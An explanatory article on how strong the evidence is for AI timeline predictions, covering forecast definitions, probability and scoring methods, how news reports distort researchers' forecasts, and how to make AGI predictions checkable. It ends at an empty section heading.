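# How strong is the evidence for predictions that machines will surpass human abilities?

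## What the predictions claim, and what kinds of evidence support them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach some level of ability that so far only people have. Researchers give these forecasts in surveys, company heads offer their own, users of forecasting websites keep revising theirs, and a few small groups derive them from quantitative models. The public usually hears a forecast as a single year. The years in forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098, though much of that spread exists because people are predicting different events.

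Forecasts of when machines will surpass people have moved much earlier. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the first round, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. In the latest round, answered in December 2024, the year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and found that all five had brought their dates forward, but it judged none of the forecasts especially reliable. This unreliability matters because an early date would leave little time to make the systems safe or to write rules for them.

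### The events people predict

The event forecast in that survey is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI would not meet this very strict definition if it outperformed people at everything except plumbing, or if it did plumbing well but cost ten times as much as a plumber.

The same survey asks about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans. In theory this hardly differs from HLMI, since an occupation is a set of tasks. Yet the researchers' date for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after their date of 2042 for HLMI, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap. The claims "all jobs automated by 2098" and "machines better at everything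 by 2042" therefore come from the same survey.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no single definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, which is much easier than performing all of it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This excludes trades such as plumbing, but the system must outperform good lawyers, not just average ones. The forecasting website Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robots. 80,000 Hours considers this definition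 too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of the field, and too lax because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The automated coder is a much narrower target. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the milestone as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, so the milestone could be reached without any layoffs. The group focuses on one occupation in a handful of firms because those engineers help build the next AI systems, and automating their work could speed up all later AI progress.

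Superintelligence goes beyond all of these. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of researchers in which the news site Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

One person could therefore consistently predict that the automated coder will arrive in 2028 and HLMI in 2042. Two forecasters disagree only if they would give different dates for the same target.

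### Ability, use and economic effect

Predictions also conflate three events that can happen years apart. Sarma and colleagues call them capability, when a machine somewhere becomes able to do a kind of work; deployment, when firms and households start using it widely for that work; and societal transformation, when wages, employment or output then change.

Two forecasts for 2030 show how large the gap can be between what AI could do and how much people will use it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. If recent trends persist, they expect leading models to complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours that year,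 according to Portfolio. Both forecasts can be right, since people may not use AI for all the work it could do.

Specialists also confuse feasibility with adoption. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's definition requires only that people *could* build the machines, and its instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some respondents may have made the same mistake, since "automation" sounds like something that happens in factories and offices. That would explain part of the 56-year gap, though nobody has shown that it does.

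### What a single year leaves out

The year in a headline usually comes from a forecast that spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2029, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2090. Those years are her 10%, 50% and 90% dates. She thinks the event is as likely as not to happen by 2040, which is called her median date. An arrival in 2033 would not count much against her forecast. The last 10% of her probability covers everything after 2090, including the possibility that the event never happens.

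Her 10% and 50% dates are 11 years apart, and her 50% and 90% dates are 50 years apart. Real forecasts are often lopsided like this. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project gives one reason, that projected growth in computing power and the research workforce slows in later years, so the remaining probability is spread over more years.

In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast for HLMI was 10% by 2027, 25% by about 2032 and 50% by 2047. The median date alone doesn't show how likely earlier dates are. It would be accurate to report either that researchers expect HLMI around 2047 or that they see a one in four chance of it by the early 2030s, but the two reports would give readers quite different impressions.

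In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another author at the AI Futures Project, estimated when the automated coder might arrive. With his inputs, the group's model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. His median date is therefore before 2030, but he gives a 20% chance that the automated coder will arrive after January 2035 or never.

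### Dates stated in 2026

The table gives median dates published in 2026. The HLMI and FAOL dates come from a survey of researchers, the automated-coder dates from a model adjusted by personal judgment, and the other two from pooled forecasts.

| Who | Target event | Median date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | mid-2030 | April 2026 |
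| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 | copy of July 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | HLMI | 2042 | answers of December 2024, published September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | answers of April and May 2026, published June 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | FAOL | 2098 | answers of December 2024, published September 2026 |

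The automated-coder forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland are the only two in the table that are for the same milestone and were issued on the same date, so the two-year gap between them is the table's only clear disagreement.

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, a condition that reports can easily omit. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the panel's median probability of AGI arriving before 2100 as 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, and the date by which the chance reaches 50% is later. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, they have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The project admits that it had not made this clear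 before, so it is uncertain whether its April dates rest on the same assumption.

Predicted dates also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues, writing early in 2026, cite 2047 as the latest survey date for HLMI, but that date came from the 2023 survey. A newer survey result had since come out, and it was already more than 18 months old when it was published. The AI Futures Project said in August that its timelines had become slightly shorter since April. It published another update in November, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at a rapidly growing pace. Given that update, Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is probably later than the one he now believes. The Metaculus users' date has instead moved later, from 2031 in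 December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, to October 2032 in July 2026.

### The kinds of evidence

Surveys collect the judgment of people who know the technology, and they can draw on thousands of researchers, who have less in common than the staff of one company. But knowing how to build a system is a different skill from predicting when a better one will come. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, writes in the *FAQ* on its method that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and asks readers to treat them as rough estimates.

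Other forecasters extend trends, such as how much computation developers can afford for training AI systems and how much each increase has improved the systems' abilities so far. Sarma and colleagues consider the computing trend somewhat useful for prediction, because hardware economics drive it and the link between computation and performance has been fairly regular.

Another kind of evidence is measured ability, where the forecaster plots test results against time and extends the line. Mertens and colleagues did this with tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Models completed roughly 60% of them in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs.

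Forecasting models compute a date by combining several trends with guesses about quantities that nobody has measured. Crowd forecasts pool the probabilities given by many people, some of whom have earned a reputation for accuracy on earlier questions. The record of past predictions does not give a date, but it helps readers judge how far to trust the people and methods that do.

### How forecasters keep score

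Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 20 events and about 14 of them occur, she is well calibrated. If only 10 occur, she is overconfident. A single event can't show whether she is well calibrated, because even if her probabilities are right, 30% of the events she rates at 70% won't happen.

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Unlike calibration, the score also reflects how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose ten of 20 events occur. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.25.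 Another who says 90% for ten of the events, nine of which occur, and 10% for the other ten, one of which occurs, is also perfectly calibrated but averages 0.09.

A median of mid-2028 for an automated coder is a 50% forecast that one will exist by then, and a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a forecaster publishes only a median, the outcome at that date can't show whether she did better or worse than a coin flip. Judging her forecast requires a probability for at least one other date, such as Halstead's 80% by January 2035.

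A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and it serves as a starting estimate. Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their systems, often become too easy within two years. If that had happened to eight of the last ten (an invented figure), 80% would be a sensible first guess for the next one. The method gives little guidance on HLMI, because machines have never overtaken people at everything before. A forecaster must pick a looser class, such as past technologies or past promises about AI, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

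### Why the evidence is indirect

Forecasts can be scored only when the predicted event has clearly happened or clearly failed to happen by a deadline. Researchers don't even agree on whether AGI already exists. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 Cybernews poll thought it did, while 3.9% thought it could never exist. The poll is too small to show much about researchers in general, but it does show disagreement. A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hinted that the company's new model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Even if HLMI arrived tomorrow beyond dispute, each forecaster would have only one result, and measuring calibration takes dozens.

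Forecasts of intermediate milestones can already be checked. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected machines to start writing simple Python code around 2027, but 80,000 Hours says this happened by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. It also says that the heads of AI companies have expected progress too soon, and that a group of superforecasters, people selected for excellent records in forecasting tournaments, made predictions in 2022 about the growth of training computation that have already failed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that real progress had been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. It also recorded that the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, contrary to the scenario.

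Using results like these to support a date for HLMI requires a further assumption that has no track record. 80,000 Hours warns of all its forecasting groups that people who are good at questions that resolve within two years may be no good at questions about something radically new. Extrapolating from measurements also requires an untested assumption. The AI Futures Project used to date the automated coder by extending METR's time horizon, which had been rising quickly and could be checked against each new model. In August it wrote that it did not know what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. It now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The speedup that would correspond to an automated coder is easier to estimate, but the current speedup is harder to measure, and part of the evidence for it is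 what a company's employees say about themselves.

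## Finding what the forecaster said behind the news report

Most people first see an AI prediction in a news report, often only in the headline. In March 2025, Tom Barfield of the news agency AFP reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". The quote comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where the sentence continues "though there are also ways it could take much longer". Amodei was writing about "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI and defines partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. AFP quoted his words correctly but applied the date to AGI instead of "powerful AI" and left out the clause that weakens the claim.

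### What to look up

A reader who wants to know what a forecaster predicted needs six things:

1. **The original document.** A link in a news article often leads to another news article, so keep going until you reach the forecaster's own paper, post, questionnaire or transcript. If there are no links, search for an unusual number from the article, such as the sample size.
2. **The date of the forecast.** For a survey, this means the days on which people answered, which the methods section normally gives. Publication can come years later.
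3. **The event**, in the forecaster's own words.
4. **All the probabilities.** If the article has one year, look for the chance attached to it and for the chances attached to other years.
5. **The conditions**, such as "if AGI arrives before 2100" or "if no government intervenes".
6. **The number of people who answered that question.** Long surveys put many questions to only some of the participants, so this can be far below the total in the headline.

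If no original turns up, the reader has only a journalist's account of a forecast and should give it little weight.

### How news coverage changes a forecast

Journalists choose which forecasts to report, and a company head who expects AGI next year makes a better story than a researcher who is unsure. A 2026 article on the technology site TechBullion has a section on company heads, with dates from Amodei, Elon Musk and others. It has only one sentence on a survey of 2,778 researchers, and that sentence gives the survey's date as 2040 instead of 2047.

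Older studies of AI news in general found a similar emphasis on companies. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets ran over eight months of 2018 in *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk.

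*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covers *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, though worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Both studies predate ChatGPT. They make it plausible that company heads get too much space, but neither compared the dates in news articles with the documents behind them, so they don't show how often a reported date is wrong. The evidence on that comes from individual cases, which people tend to notice because something went wrong.

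News reports most often change a forecast by reducing a range of dates to a single year. TechBullion reports that the median "expert estimate" for AGI has collapsed to 2033. That figure comes from Metaculus, whose nearly 2,000 contributors need not be experts and also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by less than the Metaculus contributors moved theirs for AGI.

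Some outlets misread the probabilities. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal mistook the 10% and 50% chances in the survey of 2,778 researchers for shares of the researchers, and reported that 10% of them predicted HLMI by 2027 and half by 2047. Gixtools' *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology* made the same mistake. The survey's 10% figure is an average of the researchers' forecasts, so it doesn't show how many of them expect HLMI by 2027. An average of 10% could come from ten researchers who each give a 10% chance, none of whom expects the event, or from one who is certain of it and nine who rule it out.

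News reports also confuse means with medians. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the survey's 5% estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment the mean, when it was the median. Confusing the two can make a large difference. In the following round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

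Copying makes one report look like several. Barfield's AFP story also ran in Fortune (2025), so a reader who saw it in both places had seen only one journalist's work. A shared mistake or an oddly similar phrase is a good sign that two articles come from the same source.

News coverage would matter more if it also changed what people expect, because surveys would then reflect the mood of the news as well as the researchers' knowledge. The evidence that it does is weak. Fast and Horvitz measured newspaper text, not readers' beliefs, although their title refers to "public perception". The researchers' date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Between those last two surveys, ChatGPT came out and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. Felton suggests that excitement about chatbots may have moved some of the forecasts.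 That is possible, but the chatbots were also real evidence of progress, and the surveys can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of reading about it. An experiment that gave some forecasters alarming articles and others dull ones would be much more informative.

### The Perceptron and the "three to eight years"

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded him, showed reporters the Perceptron, an early learning program that ran on an IBM 704 computer. The researchers fed it cards with squares marked on the left or the right, and after about fifty trials it began to tell the two kinds apart.

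The *New York Times* printed an agency report of the event on 8 July, under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". According to its first sentence, the Navy expected the eventual computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Further down, the report attributes to Rosenblatt the weaker claim that it would be possible *in principle* to build such brains. That claim has no date and doesn't predict what the Navy would build. The only timetable in the article was for a first machine that could read and write, which the Navy hoped to finish in about a year for $100,000.

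Going back to the forecaster doesn't always produce a more cautious forecast. Rosenblatt later complained, in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint was fair about the report's opening sentence, but according to the same report, he told journalists that the Perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does, and that Perceptrons might explore the planets. If the agency got that right, some of the exaggeration was his own.

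The second case is a quotation that nobody can check against an original. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying this, and Pamela McCorduck describes the dispute in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979). Writers still use the quotation as proof that AI researchers make absurd promises.

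Darrach may have quoted Minsky accurately, and Minsky may have regretted what he said, but without a transcript we have only Darrach's word against Minsky's. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable wishful and that many said they would need 15 years, which was also far too short. People who repeat the quotation usually leave out these doubts.

Minsky's own book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) is a better source for his view. In it, he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That was also too optimistic, but he certainly wrote it, and it gives a timescale of decades rather than the magazine quotation's eight years at most.

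### "Human-level intelligence by 2047"

In October 2025 the business news site PYMNTS covered the survey of 2,778 researchers in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The table compares that article with the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| In the news report | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Researchers released the survey "this month"; no date for the answers | Participants answered between 5 and 24 October 2023 |
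| "Human-level intelligence" (headline) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| "Could arrive by 2047" (headline) | 50% chance by 2047, 10% chance by 2027 |
| No condition | Science continues "without major negative disruption" |
| 2,778 participants | 1,714 answers on HLMI, 774 on full automation of labour |
| The date moved 13 years "compared to 2022" | It did, but the whole change came before late October 2023 |
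| The 2116 date for automating all occupations shows a lag between feasibility and social change | Both questions are about feasibility; the cause of the gap is unknown |

Below the headline, PYMNTS describes the event correctly and gives both the 10% and the 50% dates. A reader who got that far would have learned that the researchers saw some chance of HLMI within two years.

The missing date is a serious fault. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in October 2025, but the results had been public as a preprint since January 2024, when Felton and many others wrote about them. PYMNTS presented two-year-old answers as news. Their age matters because the researchers' forecast had moved by 13 years in the 14 months before they answered. PYMNTS couldn't have used the newer date of 2042, which was still unpublished, but it could have told readers how old the 2047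 figure was.

The last row of the table shows an outright error. PYMNTS explains the gap between 2047 and 2116 as the time society needs to catch up with the technology, but neither survey question was about adoption. Anyone who accepted that explanation would believe that researchers expect a lag of about 70 years between invention and use.

The forecast is longer and less dramatic when it includes the six items from the original. In October 2023, 1,714 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. On average, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

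### *AI 2027* and its "delay"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed month-by-month story of how AI might develop. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote it because it knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Such a story has to assign each event to a month, and the group chose dates near the mode, the single year they thought most likely. The mode can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

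Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027. Her median is 2029, the first year by which the probabilities add up to more than half. If she then decides that everything will take a year longer, her mode becomes 2028 and her median 2030. A journalist who compares her old mode with her new median will wrongly report that she has moved her forecast by three years.

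In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his timeline. The *Irish Examiner* reprinted the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the articles contained "substantial errors". Some had compared the mode of the old forecast with the medians of new ones. Some had also attributed the default forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs at the time.

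The story became less accurate as outlets repeated it. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), dated 7 January 2026, says *AI 2027* appeared "earlier this year", though it had come out nine months before. A blog copy of another article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), begins by stating that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills most of humanity around 2030 in only one of the two endings, and people survive in the other.

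The authors are partly to blame, because they put a year in the title and, as they admitted in their reply, had not reported their old medians very prominently. But they did qualify the year publicly. The launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, is titled *Introducing AI 2027* and has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The headlines correctly reported that Kokotajlo's dates had moved later by January 2026, but they got the size of the change wrong. They went out of date when the group shortened its timelines in later updates.

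### The Cybernews poll

News reports can describe the same poll results differently and still be accurate. In a poll that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, 39.2% of the researchers wanted frontier AI development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted the present pace to continue. Playtech put "almost 40%" in its headline. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, added the first two groups together and reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

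Neither figure is precise. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* answers is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With about 100 answers, the margin for the combined 54.9% is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the true share could be between about 45% and 65%, and may not be more than half of the researchers the poll was meant to represent. The formula also assumes a random sample, and the error could be much larger if Cybernews heard mostly from people with strong feelings about AI. Playtech does warn that the poll isn't a consensus of the scientific community.

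A news report can also drop a condition. The poll asked how plausible it was that *an AI system able to improve itself* would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* opens by reporting that nearly two-thirds of researchers found a major risk within five years plausible. It mentions the self-improving system only two sentences later, and only for the 30.4%. The condition makes a large difference because only about half of the respondents thought that self-improving AI already existed or would arrive within two years.

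### Dismissive coverage, and coverage that did it well

Sceptical stories can mislead in the same ways. The AFP story contrasted company heads' early dates with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey question was about a method, not a date, so the result doesn't show that most researchers think AGI is far away. A respondent could believe that today's approach will fail and that a better one will succeed within five years.

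The Cybernews poll shows that some researchers do hold both views. Of the 103 respondents, 54 said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said in answer to another question that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Those add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Some of them may have answered carelessly, since it is odd to think that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough. Even so, someone's doubts about current methods are a poor guide to when they expect AGI.

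The press has portrayed Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as both a sceptic and an enthusiast. Gizmodo called him a famous "non-believer" in superintelligence because he had described its pursuit as absurd. TechBullion reported that in February 2026 he predicted AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. He could hold both opinions, since he could expect a technology soon and still think it absurd to pursue. A reader would have to find both interviews to know what he meant.

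Other reporters included details that help readers interpret the forecasts. The Decoder covered the survey of 2,778 researchers under a headline about their disagreement and noted that they had answered in October 2023. Portfolio reported the next round's 10% response rate and explained that a differently worded question had produced a much later date. Despite its alarming title, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* included Kokotajlo's reminder that 2027 had never been a certainty.

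It is harder to tell what a stated 10% means. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of extinction can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anybody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 needs to be interpreted with the same caution.

Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of researchers in another survey agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, and added that the question hadn't mentioned any timeline. That one added sentence kept readers from mistaking an opinion about whether AGI will come for a forecast of when.

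## Rewriting a prediction so that it can be checked

A forecaster's exact words can still be too vague to be proved wrong. The last of the nine forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, reads in full, "AGI 2027." Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, predicted the opposite: "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)". Neither statement includes a definition of AGI, so both men could claim at the end of 2027 to have been right.

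A checkable prediction has to specify the tasks, the people whose work sets the standard, the cost limit, the permitted tools, the deadline, the judge and the probability.

### Filling in the gaps

Company heads often don't say clearly which tasks they expect AI to do, and 80,000 Hours lists unclear definitions as a weakness of the dates they predict. Anthropic predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 AI would match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This sounds like a forecast that AI will make Nobel-winning discoveries, which usually take years. *2025 in ai predictions* offers a narrower reading, in which AI does only work that a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks. The narrower version could come true long before the broader one. Anthropic could show which it meant by stating how long the tasks would take a person.

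IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people also dispute which humans should set the standard. Most adults can't prepare a company's tax return, so a machine that does it better than most people may still be worse than any accountant. A prediction that a machine will do it better than the median accountant can be tested.

Whether a system passes can depend on the tools it is allowed to use. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers raised GLM-5.1's success rate on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% by changing only the tools, context and feedback available to it. A forecast that GLM-5.1 would reach 60% would have been false with the first setup and true with the second. Cost also matters because a developer can often get a better answer by paying for many attempts and keeping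 the best one.

A prediction should name who will judge whether it came true, or at least say how that will be decided. The betting-site question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to be settled by whatever "industry experts" agreed on. One user refused to bet because they thought such experts were biased. The experts might also disagree, and the question had no rule for that.

Even careful forecasters miss some of the gaps in a prediction's wording. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster rereads her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought it clearly wrong by the summer, but found the case more ambiguous when she scored it.

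### Three definitions compared

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, one on "weakly general AI" and a harder one on the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel, LEAP, about AGI. The table lists the main conditions of each question. The LEAP column is based on *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about grading AGI predictions.

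| | Metaculus: weakly general AI | Metaculus: first general AI system | LEAP: AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | No separate test |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of a broad question set and 90% on average; 90% on interview-level programming problems | Outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work |
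| Other tasks | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a suitable robot body | None |
| Limits | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data; under 100 hours of play | One system must do everything | Cost at most five times that of a person |

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the four tasks for weakly general AI as ones that a typical college-educated person could easily do. The Winograd schemas are questions about what a word refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every task except the Atari game as done: GPT-3 had done the schemas, GPT-4 the mathematics and GPT-4.5 the Turing test.

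Those are three different models, but Metaculus requires a single "unified" system. The definition that Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes rules out a set of sub-systems that each handle one test. A newer model could probably pass all three of Mollick's tests, but somebody would have to demonstrate it. The limit on SAT exams is even harder to verify, because outsiders rarely know exactly what a company trained its model on.

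Opinions about which condition is hardest have changed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked the Turing test because it is the only one of the four in which people actively try to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, the only condition still unmet three years later was the one involving a video game from 1984. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the other three conditions a 95% chance of being met by some date, and the game 40%. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.95³ × 0.4, or about 34%. Even if they aren't independent, it can't exceed 40%. So a late date on this question may reflect doubts about one game more than doubts about AI in general.

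In the Metaculus question about the first general AI system, the model car task is the obvious obstacle, because a program that could do every office job would still fail without good robotic control. The rules for judging success are much less strict than the tasks, though. Metaculus accepts a direct demonstration, a vote by a committee of three, or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the conditions, so a company could in principle settle the question without running all the tests.

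LEAP's definition does not involve robots and allows AI to cost more than a person, whereas high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) must be cheaper. LEAP's definition is demanding because of the range of work it covers and because it uses the top tenth of professionals as the standard. Summaries disagree about the range. Lee gives it as 90% of non-physical work, while others give it as every mainly non-physical occupation. Under the second version, a single occupation in which people stayed ahead would delay AGI, so anyone using LEAP's date should copy the definition from the questionnaire.

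### Two versions of "AGI 2027"

Benaich and his co-authors normally avoid vague predictions. They promise a named event, a threshold and a deadline for every forecast, on the page of the State of AI Report (2026) that explains its grading. But "AGI 2027" has no threshold, and its deadline is unclear because the forecasts cover the 12 months after October 2026, while most readers would take "2027" to run until 31 December. The authors will grade the forecasts in the 2027 edition.

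Readers have already supplied their own meanings. In *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, a columnist on the Hong Kong news site etnet wrote that the report predicts AI will surpass the broad level of human intelligence, but that definition is the columnist's own.

Lee considers a defence of the missing definition. Nobody agrees on what AGI is, and whoever picks a definition largely decides the answer, so leaving it out might be more honest. But a forecaster with that worry can publish two definitions and give a probability for each, as in these invented versions:

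| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 tasks from 20 desk jobs, each taking a person up to eight hours | Month-long projects from 100 non-physical occupations |
| People to match | The median worker in each job | The 90th-percentile professional in each occupation |
| Pass mark | Half of the tasks | 90 of the 100 occupations |
| Cost limit | None | A professional's pay for the same project |
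| Permitted tools | Internet, software and any setup the developer chooses | Internet, software and one setup for all projects, with no human help |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Three professionals per task, who don't know whether a person or a machine did it | The same |
| Probability | 70% | 5% |

Suppose that by the deadline one system matches the median worker on 120 of the 200 tasks but fails to complete most month-long projects. Version A has then come true, but version B hasn't. The forecaster's Brier scores are 0.09 for version A and 0.0025 for version B, both good. Someone who had treated "AGI 2027" as a certainty would score 0 on version A, which is perfect, and 1 on version B, which is the worst possible score.

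Both versions need a rule for what happens if nobody pays for the test, which would be expensive for version B. Benaich didn't write or agree to either version, so a reader who uses one should ask him whether it captures what he meant, and shouldn't report a failure of version B as a failure of his prediction.

### How the State of AI authors grade themselves

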